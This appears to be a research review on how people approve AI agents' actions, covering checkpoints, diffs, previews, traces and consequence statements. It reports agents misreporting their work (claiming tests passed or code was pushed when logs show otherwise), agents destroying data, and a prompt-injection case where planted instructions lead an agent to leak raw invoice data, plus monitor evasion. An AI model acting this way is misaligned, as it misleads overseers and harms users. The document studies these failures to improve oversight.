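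The model counts only time, which is a more serious limitation for an approval step. Redoing a deletion doesn't bring the customers back, so a checkpoint after step 3 comes too late. Under the model, more reliable agents also get fewer checks, even if their remaining errors are disastrous. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work add compulsory checks for high-stakes actions. In the clean-up, the developer should approve the deletion before it runs, wherever the model places the other checks.

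The model also assumes that a reviewer who looks at a wrong step will see that it is wrong. In the researchers' own observations, eight participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Some of these errors were matters of judgement, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. However, the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. Missing an error at a checkpoint can also make it harder to find later. The model treats everything before the checkpoint as correct, so someone following it to trace the problem would start looking after the step that caused it.

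### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible because plans are in ordinary language and users see far fewer of them than commands.

But plans may also need changing more often. The agent writes the plan when it knows least about what the user wants, and the user can easily add a forgotten detail by rejecting it. This could explain the whole difference in rejection rates. Suppose that users reject 80% of both the plans and the commands that need changing, and none of the others. They would reject 39% of plans if about 49% needed changing, and 3% of commands if about 4% did. Slipping a harmful step into some plans, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands, would help separate the two explanations.

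The closest evidence comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study in which 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. The assistant carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, three with correct plans and three with flawed ones. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

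One task required two currency transactions. The plan put both into a single step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction if nobody edited the plan. In the two groups that couldn't edit, only 11% and 20% of participants said they didn't trust this plan to produce the right outcome. Among those who could edit, the success rate rose from zero to just 10% and 13%, although a tutorial had explained the rule about steps. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

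Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but on average their edits made all three correct plans worse. In an alarm-setting task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit the plan but not supervise the actions. People can therefore change plans often without finding the important flaws, so a 39% rejection rate doesn't establish that users catch bad plans.

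Supervising the actions helped with errors that no plan could have revealed. In a travel task, the plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people approve or change each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. He et al. conclude that involving people in the actions helps more consistently than involving them in the plan, although neither made a reliable difference across all six tasks. Involvement in planning also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

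Participants couldn't return to the plan once the assistant had started, so someone who then noticed the missing currency transaction couldn't add a step for it. An agent that asks for approval of its plan should let the user reopen the plan later, and approval of the plan shouldn't count as approval of a dangerous command that the agent hasn't written yet.

### Interrupting someone who is busy

Participants in the checkpoint study watched a loading screen while the agent worked. A developer is more likely to be writing an email or fixing other code, so the prompt will interrupt them.

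Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, measured how such an interruption affects people's responses. They taught 24 people which permissions a browser extension should never have, then scanned their brains as they accepted or rejected a series of requests. When participants had to keep a seven-digit code in mind while answering, they got 22.9% of the requests wrong, compared with 8.8% when the request came after they had recalled the code and 7.4% when there was no code. Interruptions also reduced activity in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain involved in recalling facts, and people with larger reductions tended to have larger increases in errors.

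A second experiment used a real Chrome browser message that offers to remove unwanted software. The 856 participants thought their job was to watch a short video and summarise it. They ignored the message 22% of the time when it appeared while they waited for a page to load, and 24% of the time while they waited for a file to process. They ignored it 44% to 46% of the time when it appeared between activities, such as just after the video, and 74% to 87% of the time when it appeared in the middle of one. The rate was highest among people who were copying a code from one page to another.

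This experiment tested only the first stage of review, which is noticing the message. Someone who clicked "Dismiss" without reading counted as having responded. A permission prompt that stops the agent is harder to ignore than a message at the edge of a browser window, so a busy user may click "approve" to get rid of it. The brain-scan experiment is closer to an approval step because participants had to judge each request, and interruption roughly tripled their errors.

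Most pending changes can wait for a better moment to ask. The software could hold the `DELETE` command until the developer stops typing or returns to the agent's window, while the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on the deletion. A veto with a thirty-second limit doesn't allow this delay.

### Pilots who approved more than they expected

Airline pilots have long worked with automation that proposes an action and waits for their consent. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them new instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene. The pilots often failed to detect these conflicts, especially under time pressure.

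The conflicts were of two kinds defined in Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a *goal conflict*, the instruction itself is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the automation carries out the instruction in a way the pilot didn't expect or want. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

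The faulty `DELETE` is an error of this sort. It would remove the old test records, as the developer expects, but also the records of 8,000 customers. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why people miss such additional effects. Pilots in automated cockpits tend to check particular displays to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, so they don't look where an additional effect would show. On some flight computers, for instance, changing the landing runway also deletes the altitude limits set for the descent, which pilots don't expect and often fail to notice.

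Being more suspicious of the automation may not solve the problem. Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), reports that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automated systems contributed to missed conflicts. It also cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

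Asking at a quiet moment would remove some of the time pressure that made the pilots' performance worse. The developer could then take a minute over the `DELETE` command, and would probably use that minute to check that the command covers the old test records. But they would find the 8,000 customers only if they looked for something they have no reason to expect.

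## Showing the change: before-and-after views and previews

A reviewer may catch an unexpected effect if the screen shows it. The usual display for a file edit is a *diff*, which marks what the edit adds, removes or alters. A diff of the faulty `DELETE` would not help, because the command's effect depends on what is in the table. A command needs a *preview*, also called a dry run, which reports the effects a change would have without carrying it out.

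### Why a diff fills with noise

Most code review tools compare two versions of a file line by line. They look for the *longest common subsequence*, which is the longest list of lines that appear in both versions in the same order. They treat those lines as unchanged and show every other old line as removed and every other new line as added.

To find the list, the program can work through longer and longer beginnings of the two files. If *L*(*i*, *j*) is the number of lines that the first *i* old lines and the first *j* new lines have in common, then

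*L*(*i*, *j*) = *L*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1 if old line *i* and new line *j* are identical, and otherwise the larger of *L*(*i* − 1, *j*) and *L*(*i*, *j* − 1).

A diff of two files with *n* and *m* lines, *L* of them in common, shows *n* + *m* − 2*L* changed lines. Git, the most widely used version control program, has a faster method that usually gives the same result.

A line-by-line comparison treats two lines as different unless they match exactly, so renaming a variable marks every line that mentions it, and indenting a block marks the whole block. Because matching lines have to stay in order, a moved paragraph appears as removed in one place and added in another, and a reader can't easily tell whether somebody also altered a word in it. Many tools can colour moved lines differently or ignore changes in spacing. Ignoring spacing is risky in a language like Python, where indentation determines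 which lines a condition controls.

Suppose the developer asks the agent to rename `level` to `tier` in the code that sets customer discounts. Customers at levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, and those at level 5 or above 25%. The agent proposes this:

```
-def discount(level):
+def discount(tier):
     rate = 0
-    if level >= 2 and level < 5:
+    if tier > 2 and tier < 5:
         rate = 0.10
-    if level >= 5:
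+    if tier >= 5:
         rate = 0.25
-    log(level, rate)
+    log(tier, rate)
     return rate
```

Each version has eight lines and they share four, so the diff has 8 + 8 − 2 × 4 = 8 changed lines. Six of these contain only the rename. The other two are the old and new versions of the first condition, where `>=` also becomes `>`, so every customer at level 2 loses the discount. Many tools highlight the altered words within a line, but here they would highlight five new names along with the one deleted equals sign. In a real project the rename might touch 200 lines, and a reviewer who has seen thirty correct ones has little reason to read the next one closely.

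### Comparing structure instead of lines

A structural diff first parses each version into a tree, in which the function, its conditions, the comparisons and the variables are separate nodes. It then matches the nodes of one tree with those of the other. Spacing usually isn't part of the tree, so reformatting disappears from the result, and the program can report a moved function as a move. For the discount code, it would find six altered nodes: five names and one comparison. A further step can recognise that the five names all refer to the same variable and combine them:

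```
Renamed: level -> tier (5 places)
Changed: tier >= 2  ->  tier > 2
```

A developer without such a tool can get much the same result by using their editor to rename the variable in the old version, then comparing that with the agent's version. The diff then shows only the two lines that still differ.

This approach needs a parser for each language, and it relies on the tool to identify harmless changes correctly. If the function already had another variable called `tier`, the rename would mix up two values, and folding it into one line would hide the mistake. The tool should therefore let the reviewer expand the folded lines.

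*RAID* (2021) presents a tool that marks *refactoring*, meaning changes to the structure of code that don't alter its behaviour. Eight developers shared their ideas and practices in the study. Their views can help improve such a tool, but measuring the share of defects that reviewers catch would need many more people and some hidden defects.

### Change blindness

People can miss even a large difference between two views if something interrupts the switch from one to the other, an effect psychologists call *change blindness*. In a demonstration that Ronald Rensink and colleagues made famous in the 1990s, a photograph alternates with an edited copy, with a brief blank screen in between. Viewers often watch for many seconds before they notice, for example, that an aeroplane's engine keeps disappearing. Without the blank, they usually notice at once, because only the engine flickers. The blank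 makes the whole picture flicker, so viewers have to remember one version and compare it with the other piece by piece.

A reader comparing two documents side by side has to look back and forth, remembering one while reading the other. A side-by-side view therefore needs to line up matching passages and highlight the differences. An inline view puts the old line directly above the new one, which makes a short edit such as `>=` to `>` easier to compare. It works less well for a rewritten paragraph, because the reader has to piece together the new version from fragments.

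Flickering between versions can help reviewers spot changes if both versions appear in exactly the same place with no blank between them. Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930 by switching between two photographs of the same patch of sky. The method suits page layouts, maps and charts, but not most text, because one inserted line shifts everything below it and makes it all flicker. The reviewer should control the switch with a key, since rapid automatic flashing can trigger seizures in some people.

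These recommendations extend findings about pictures to documents and code, so they are less certain than the laboratory effect. Even so, if an agent revises a pending change while the reviewer is reading it, and the page goes blank as it reloads, the reviewer may not notice the revision.

### How much to show, and in what order

The amount of material on the screen seems to matter more than its arrangement. In Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli's *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, 50 people, nearly all professional developers, reviewed one small and two large code changes with hidden defects. On average, they found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

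Some of that gap could come from the choice of defects, so the researchers compared a single type, in which the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order. Reviewers found it 76% of the time in the small change. They found a defect of the same type 36% of the time in one of the large changes, when it was the first large change they reviewed. Everyone reviewed the small change before the large ones, so tiredness may have contributed, although the gap was about as big for the first large change as for the second.

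The obvious way to handle a large change is to split it into smaller ones. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 28 developers and students, who reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a small arcade game. The changes combined a new behaviour for one enemy with a reorganisation of existing code, and the researchers had planted three defects in them. Half the participants received everything in one pull request, and half received the two parts separately.

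| | One mixed change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found (of 42 chances) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Splitting the change therefore seems to have helped reviewers recognise correct code, which should lower the wrong refusal rate, but there is no sign that it raised the catch rate. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on defects found. The pull request was also short, and splitting may help more with a change that includes a 200-line rename, because a reviewer could check the rename by machine and read only the rest.

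#### The last file in the list

Common review tools list the files in a change alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested how file order affects reviewers. They gave 106 people a change with five files of similar length and planted one defect in the first file and another in the last. For about half the participants, they swapped the positions of those two files.

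One defect was almost the same as the one in the discount example. According to the documentation, customers at levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code checked for a level above 2. When the file with this defect came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found the defect. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did. The widely repeated figure of 64% comes from this result and is the drop in the *odds* of finding the defect, while the probability fell by about 41%.

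The other defect was a missing `break` statement that let the program run on into the wrong case. 52% of participants found it when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most didn't think the file's position had affected them; 73% said so about the discount defect.

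Developers express more worry when asked a general question. In a survey of 1,355 developers reported in *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), 64% feared that the default order might make them miss bugs, and only 10% considered alphabetical order the best.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) then looked for the effect in real projects. *Does Order Matter?* analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that 56.7% of files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The difference is small, and position may not be the cause. A file can be thirtieth only in a change with at least thirty files, and names that come late in the alphabet may belong to different kinds of code. The measure is also loose, since it counts more than half of all files as buggy. Size had a clearer effect, with each additional file in a pull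 request lowering by about 8.7% the odds that any given file received a comment.

It is less clear which order is better. Baum and colleagues tested a theory that related parts should appear together, such as a function and the code that calls it. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the orders predicted to be better and 7.0 with those predicted to be worse, but the means were much closer (9.9 and 9.1) and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study had fewer participants than planned, so it doesn't rule out a useful effect.

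Another of their results partly supports grouping. People with more working memory found somewhat more of the defects that require combining information from several places, but working memory made almost no difference for other defects. The researchers measured it by having people remember letters while doing sums. A display that puts the relevant places on one screen would leave the reviewer less to remember.

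The safest conclusion from Fregnan and colleagues' experiment is that the riskiest file should come first. This only shifts reviewers' attention, because another file then comes last, so it helps only if the software or the author can tell which file is risky. If an agent names its own files, it can accidentally determine their order in an alphabetical list, and the interface should prevent this.

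#### Code written by agents

These experiments used changes that people had prepared. Evidence on agents' code comes mostly from project records, which list who reviewed a change but not whether they understood it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted to popular projects. About 13,000 of them had a recorded review. Of those, 59% were reviewed only by other agents and 10% only by humans. A maintainer may read a pull request without leaving a comment, so people probably looked at more of them than the records show.

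When people do comment, they seem to need more discussion if the code is AI-generated. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The AI-generated code may have been harder to understand or had more faults, or reviewers may have been more suspicious of it. An experiment like Fregnan and colleagues', but with agent-written changes, could distinguish these explanations.

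### A command is not a preview

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or were vulnerable to attacks that would do so. In 31 of them, an approval prompt that gave the user too little information was a contributing cause. In one case, the user had to approve `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. In another, the user asked the agent to replace one word in a file. The agent wrote a long line of shell code to do it, and the prompt included an option to skip future approvals for the editing command in that code.

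In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval. A clearer prompt wouldn't have helped these users directly, although some might have kept the prompts on if there had been fewer. The reports come from people who chose to post about a problem, so they show how prompts fail but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

For the customer table, a preview can be a query that uses the same condition as the `DELETE` but only counts the rows:

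```
Rows that match:     8,400
  is_test = true:      400
  is_test = false:   8,000
```

The total alone helps only a developer who knows roughly how many test records there are. The breakdown is much clearer, but someone has to know to group by `is_test`, and the agent that left that column out of the command may leave it out here too. Listing ten matching rows chosen at random avoids this problem, since about 95% of the matching rows are live customers. Listing the *first* ten would be misleading, because many of the oldest records are test records.

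#### Staging and snapshots

The effects of many commands can't be predicted by a query, only discovered by running them. Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS that lets an agent run such commands without touching the real files. It *stages* every change, which means that it stores new and altered files separately and shows the agent a combined view, as if the changes had taken place. At the end, the user sees a list of the files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and either commits or discards the changes. The agent can't commit its own changes.

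The system also takes a *snapshot* after each command and gives the agent a list of what that command changed. If the agent sees a problem, it can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and reversed it in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them as part of the job. One of these involved a deployment script that copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original.

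All the changes in those three tasks were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But the test included no people, and damage that looked normal to the agent might also look normal to a person. A long session could produce a list of hundreds of files, with the deleted folder near the end.

Staging can't reverse the leak of a secret once the agent has read it. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before the agent opens a protected file, and the prompt names the file and the operation instead of the command. Because changes inside the project don't need a prompt, YoloFS averaged 0.4 prompts per task on 112 routine file tasks, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the agent succeeded about as often. But YoloFS covers only files, so an email or a `DELETE` sent to a remote database would take effect immediately.

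#### Infrastructure plans

Terraform, the tool that Grigorev's agent used to delete the production database, has had a preview command, `terraform plan`, for years. It compares the configuration files with Terraform's record of existing resources and with the cloud provider's current settings. It then lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy, with a total for each. Grigorev noticed an earlier problem on the evening of the deletion because of a total like this. A plan for `terraform destroy` would have listed the production database among the resources to be destroyed.

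A plan marks some values as "known after apply" because the provider assigns them only when it creates the resource. The plan also can't show whether the provider will refuse a request, for instance because the account has reached a limit, or what a script will do on a new server.

The more serious gap in a Terraform plan is that it describes resources but not what depends on them. An empty test database and one full of student submissions each add one to the number of resources to be destroyed. The reviewer has to know which is which, or the company has to add that information to the plan, such as each database's size and when somebody last used it.

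### Text with no earlier version

A diff of a new document marks every line as added, so it doesn't direct the reviewer to any particular part. A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply to a patient faces the same problem. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors.

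On average, the 20 doctors missed about two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The exact rate is uncertain with so few doctors and errors, but one unusually hard draft can't explain the result, since at least 13 doctors missed each of the four.

Checking AI-drafted replies more carefully would take time, and saving time is a major reason for using them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves.

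Showing reference material beside a draft can make checking faster. If a draft tells a patient to keep taking a medicine, the software could show the current prescription and the latest relevant test result beside that sentence. For routine letters, it could show a diff between the draft and the clinic's standard version. The simulation included neither arrangement, so their effect on the catch rate is unknown.

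Some of the faulty drafts left out something important. Omissions are harder to show because software can't highlight a sentence that isn't there. A doctor may agree with every line of a fluent reply and not notice that the advice to come in that day is missing. A checklist of what the reply must cover could help.

### Running only what the reviewer saw

The screen must show exactly what the software will run, and the approval must lapse if any of it changes. Otherwise, however good the display is, the software could run something the reviewer didn't approve. In 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after staff approved a transaction that wasn't what it appeared to be.

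To enforce the rule, the software can compute a *hash* of the pending change when displaying it. A hash is a short code that, for practical purposes, changes if even one character of the content does. The software stores the hash with the approval. Just before execution, the program that runs the change computes the hash again and cancels the run if the two don't match.

The hash has to cover everything that determines the command's effect. For `python3 setup.py`, that includes the contents of `setup.py`, because otherwise the agent could edit the file after approval without changing the command. The hash also has to cover the folder, user account and database the command will use. If the script downloads and runs code from the internet, the software should fetch the code before the review and run that saved copy.

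A prompt that shows only the first line of a long command hides the rest. Some invisible characters can change the order in which text appears on screen, so that a line of code looks different from what the computer will run. The software should display visible codes in their place.

The state of the system can change too. Terraform partly addresses this by refusing to apply a saved plan if its record of the resources has changed since the plan was made. For the customer table, the software could save the identifiers of the 400 test records shown to the developer in a corrected preview and delete only those rows, because running the condition again an hour later might match rows that the developer never saw.

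On GitHub, a project can choose to cancel existing approvals whenever the author adds to a pull request. Reviewers then get more requests for approval, some for a corrected spelling in a comment. Showing the reviewer only what has changed since they last approved makes the second review quick, but the full change should still be available. Letting the software keep the approval whenever an edit is small would be unsafe, because removing `AND is_test = true` from a correct command is a small edit that would cause the command to delete 8,000 customers.

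## Summarising the change: action summaries, traces and consequence statements

A preview covers one command, but a reviewer may have to judge a whole session's work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed sessions in which developers used coding agents and found a median of 59 actions per session. The *trace* is the record of these actions that the reviewer sees. In the customer table example, it might contain forty file reads, a dozen queries and, near the end, the proposed `DELETE` command. The developer can read the whole trace or rely on a summary such as "This removes the old test records".

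Reviewers tend not to read long records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that set its developers a target of doubling their output with AI. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, people made 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as reviewers had made on code in early 2024. The rate for other code also fell, to 46% of the early 2024 level, so AI assistance explains only part of the decline.

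The one-line summary takes a second to read, but it doesn't mention the 8,000 live customers. Whether a better summary is possible depends partly on who or what writes it.

### Summaries that the agent writes

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' closing messages with logs in which the surrounding software, not the agent, recorded every action. Across 5,851 sessions and 355,942 actions, a closing message referred to about one action in eleven on average. A typical message made four claims, so it had to leave out most of the session, and few developers would want a line for every file the agent opened. The figure doesn't show whether agents leave out harmful actions in particular. Messages were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

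Unsupported claims are a bigger problem. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no push. The researchers hand-checked 99 claims that simple text matching couldn't settle and found a supporting action for 36. Claims selected this way aren't typical, and some of the missing actions may have happened outside the session. The researchers also used a model to judge such claims across the whole dataset, but it agreed poorly with the hand check, so it is unclear how common unsupported claims are.

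Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether agents describe what they planned instead of what they did. They reduced the plan (*P*), the log (*G*) and the closing message (*R*) to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

score = [LCS(*R*, *P*) − LCS(*R*, *G*)] / length of *R*,

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the same quantity that diff tools use. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests and then claims all three steps. The message has three steps in common with the plan and two with the log, so the score is (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33.

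Scores were higher in sessions where the agent strayed further from its plan (rank correlation 0.55), but the formula produces part of this correlation. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the plan is a subsequence of the log, so the message can't match the plan better than the log and the score can't be positive. Some correlation would tend to appear even if agents never confused the plan with the log. The push that never happened is clearer evidence of the problem, but it is a single case.

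Agents also write the descriptions of their pull requests. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 descriptions by whether their length, the file types they mentioned and the kind of task fitted the actual change. The score flagged 1.7% as badly mismatched. That figure is only a rough guide, because the score missed 45% of the mismatches among 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, and it can't detect a description that gets one condition wrong.

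The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. The summary "This removes the old test records" would count as an omission. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) suggests that agents have more trouble summarising a whole pull request than describing its individual commits (saved steps). Measured by text similarity, they did better than people on commits but worse on pull requests.

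Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This gap may not mean that maintainers notice bad descriptions, because more than half of the flagged pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that a pull request contains any changes at all, so some of these may have been unfinished. Maintainers accepted 62.5% of the 128 flagged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex.

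### Summaries from the change itself

A second model can write the summary without seeing the agent's account. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which one model lists what the changed code does. Another model compares that list with what the developer wanted, as inferred from the conversation with the agent and from linked documents. For the customer table, the list would include "deletes every customer created before 2025", which visibly differs from "remove the old test records".

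The system's ratings of the mismatch between change and request agreed closely with human ratings on 118 changes (0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of changes at each level of mismatch. In ordinary work most changes are probably close to the request, so a larger share of the system's warnings could be false alarms.

A program can also assemble a summary from recorded events, such as the commands the agent ran and the number of rows each one would affect. This summary won't report that tests passed if nothing ran them, but it can still include the wrong facts. "One command, one table, no errors" would accurately summarise the faulty `DELETE` but be no more useful than the agent's own description. The preview's count of rows by `is_test`, which comes from the same database, would probably stop the developer.

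### Redesigning the trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make traces easier to check. They ran three studies using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once with the standard trace, which lists every action alongside summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. Participants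 found the trace long and repetitive, and several checked it only if the final answer looked wrong.

The second study compared three shorter designs by asking participants to judge whether finished answers were correct. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps as connected boxes. The *citation* design was a paragraph with links to screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It then listed the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests.

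| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 seconds |

Each design had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences. But the participants' comments suggest why a flowchart might perform badly. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the agent's four-step clean-up of the customer table would also look reasonable, because it would be the same with or without the missing condition.

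#### Faster, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace, linking each requirement and assumption to the text and screenshots that supported it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a standardised difference of 0.18 (Hedges' *g*, on which 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one (*g* = −0.65), but that comparison covers few trials and its 95% interval includes zero. Across all answers, the new interface saved about 12 seconds on average.

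The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because participants rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two when using the standard trace.

Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 (*g* = 0.85). The size of this effect is very uncertain because each interface had only 11 missed errors, but the checklist is a plausible cause. The researchers wrote it by hand and followed the agent's trace even where the trace was false, so participants saw a green tick beside requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met. A summary like this makes the agent's claims easier to read but no more accurate. The software should show a tick only after checking the evidence itself, and otherwise leave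 the requirement marked as unchecked.

The list of assumptions seems more promising. Participants liked it, and in the second study two used it to find errors. A guessed ticket price is easier to notice in a short list headed "assumptions" than among dozens of steps. For the `DELETE` command, the list would need to include "every customer created before 2025 is a test record", which the agent could write only if it had identified this as an assumption.

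### Stating the consequence of an action

Sometimes no single step looks wrong. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, the reviewer has to connect this request with what the agent put into the file several steps earlier.

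The researchers tested four versions of the approval prompt on 80 people. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of every step in order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the result. It quoted the user's restriction at the top. Just above the buttons, it stated that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It highlighted the logged events that supported this statement and left the reviewer to decide whether the result broke the restriction.

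Each version went to 20 people, who each judged six harmful and six harmless requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, instructions and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
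| The same facts, with a consequence statement | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Approvals of harmful changes were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, while approvals of harmless changes were only 4.2 points lower, so people weren't simply refusing more of everything. However, someone who answers 50 prompts a day would spend about 32 minutes on them with the full log, compared with 14 with the short description, which is a reason to keep detailed prompts for the changes that need them.

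The effect of organising the same information better is less certain. People with the consequence statement approved 10 fewer harmful requests than people with the log. Adjusting for differences such as task type gave an estimate of 7.9 points fewer, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the statement may have had no effect on harmful approvals. It seemed to save about 5.4 seconds per decision (interval 0.1 to 11.0).

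The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and Hossain and colleagues don't say whether they assigned people to the four versions at random. The analysis was exploratory, since the researchers hadn't preregistered it. Half of the requests were harmful, which would make most people more suspicious than they are at work.

The statement made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. The numbers are small, but one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. The researchers suggest showing the chain step by step.

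#### Where the statement comes from

To produce these statements, a monitoring program records which files the agent reads and writes. Each new file inherits the sources of everything the agent used to make it, so renaming or copying a file doesn't hide where its contents came from. This rule is deliberately cautious and can mislead, because even a proper file of totals is traced to the raw invoice rows the agent added up. The statement therefore needs to show whether the agent copied the rows or only calculated from them.

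Participants saw only correct statements, but a real monitor makes errors. In a separate test with 120 harmful actions, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. It flagged 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 60 of 80 when the researchers designed attacks to evade it. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the statements might be less likely to catch what the monitor misses. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include wrong statements and measure whether people notice.

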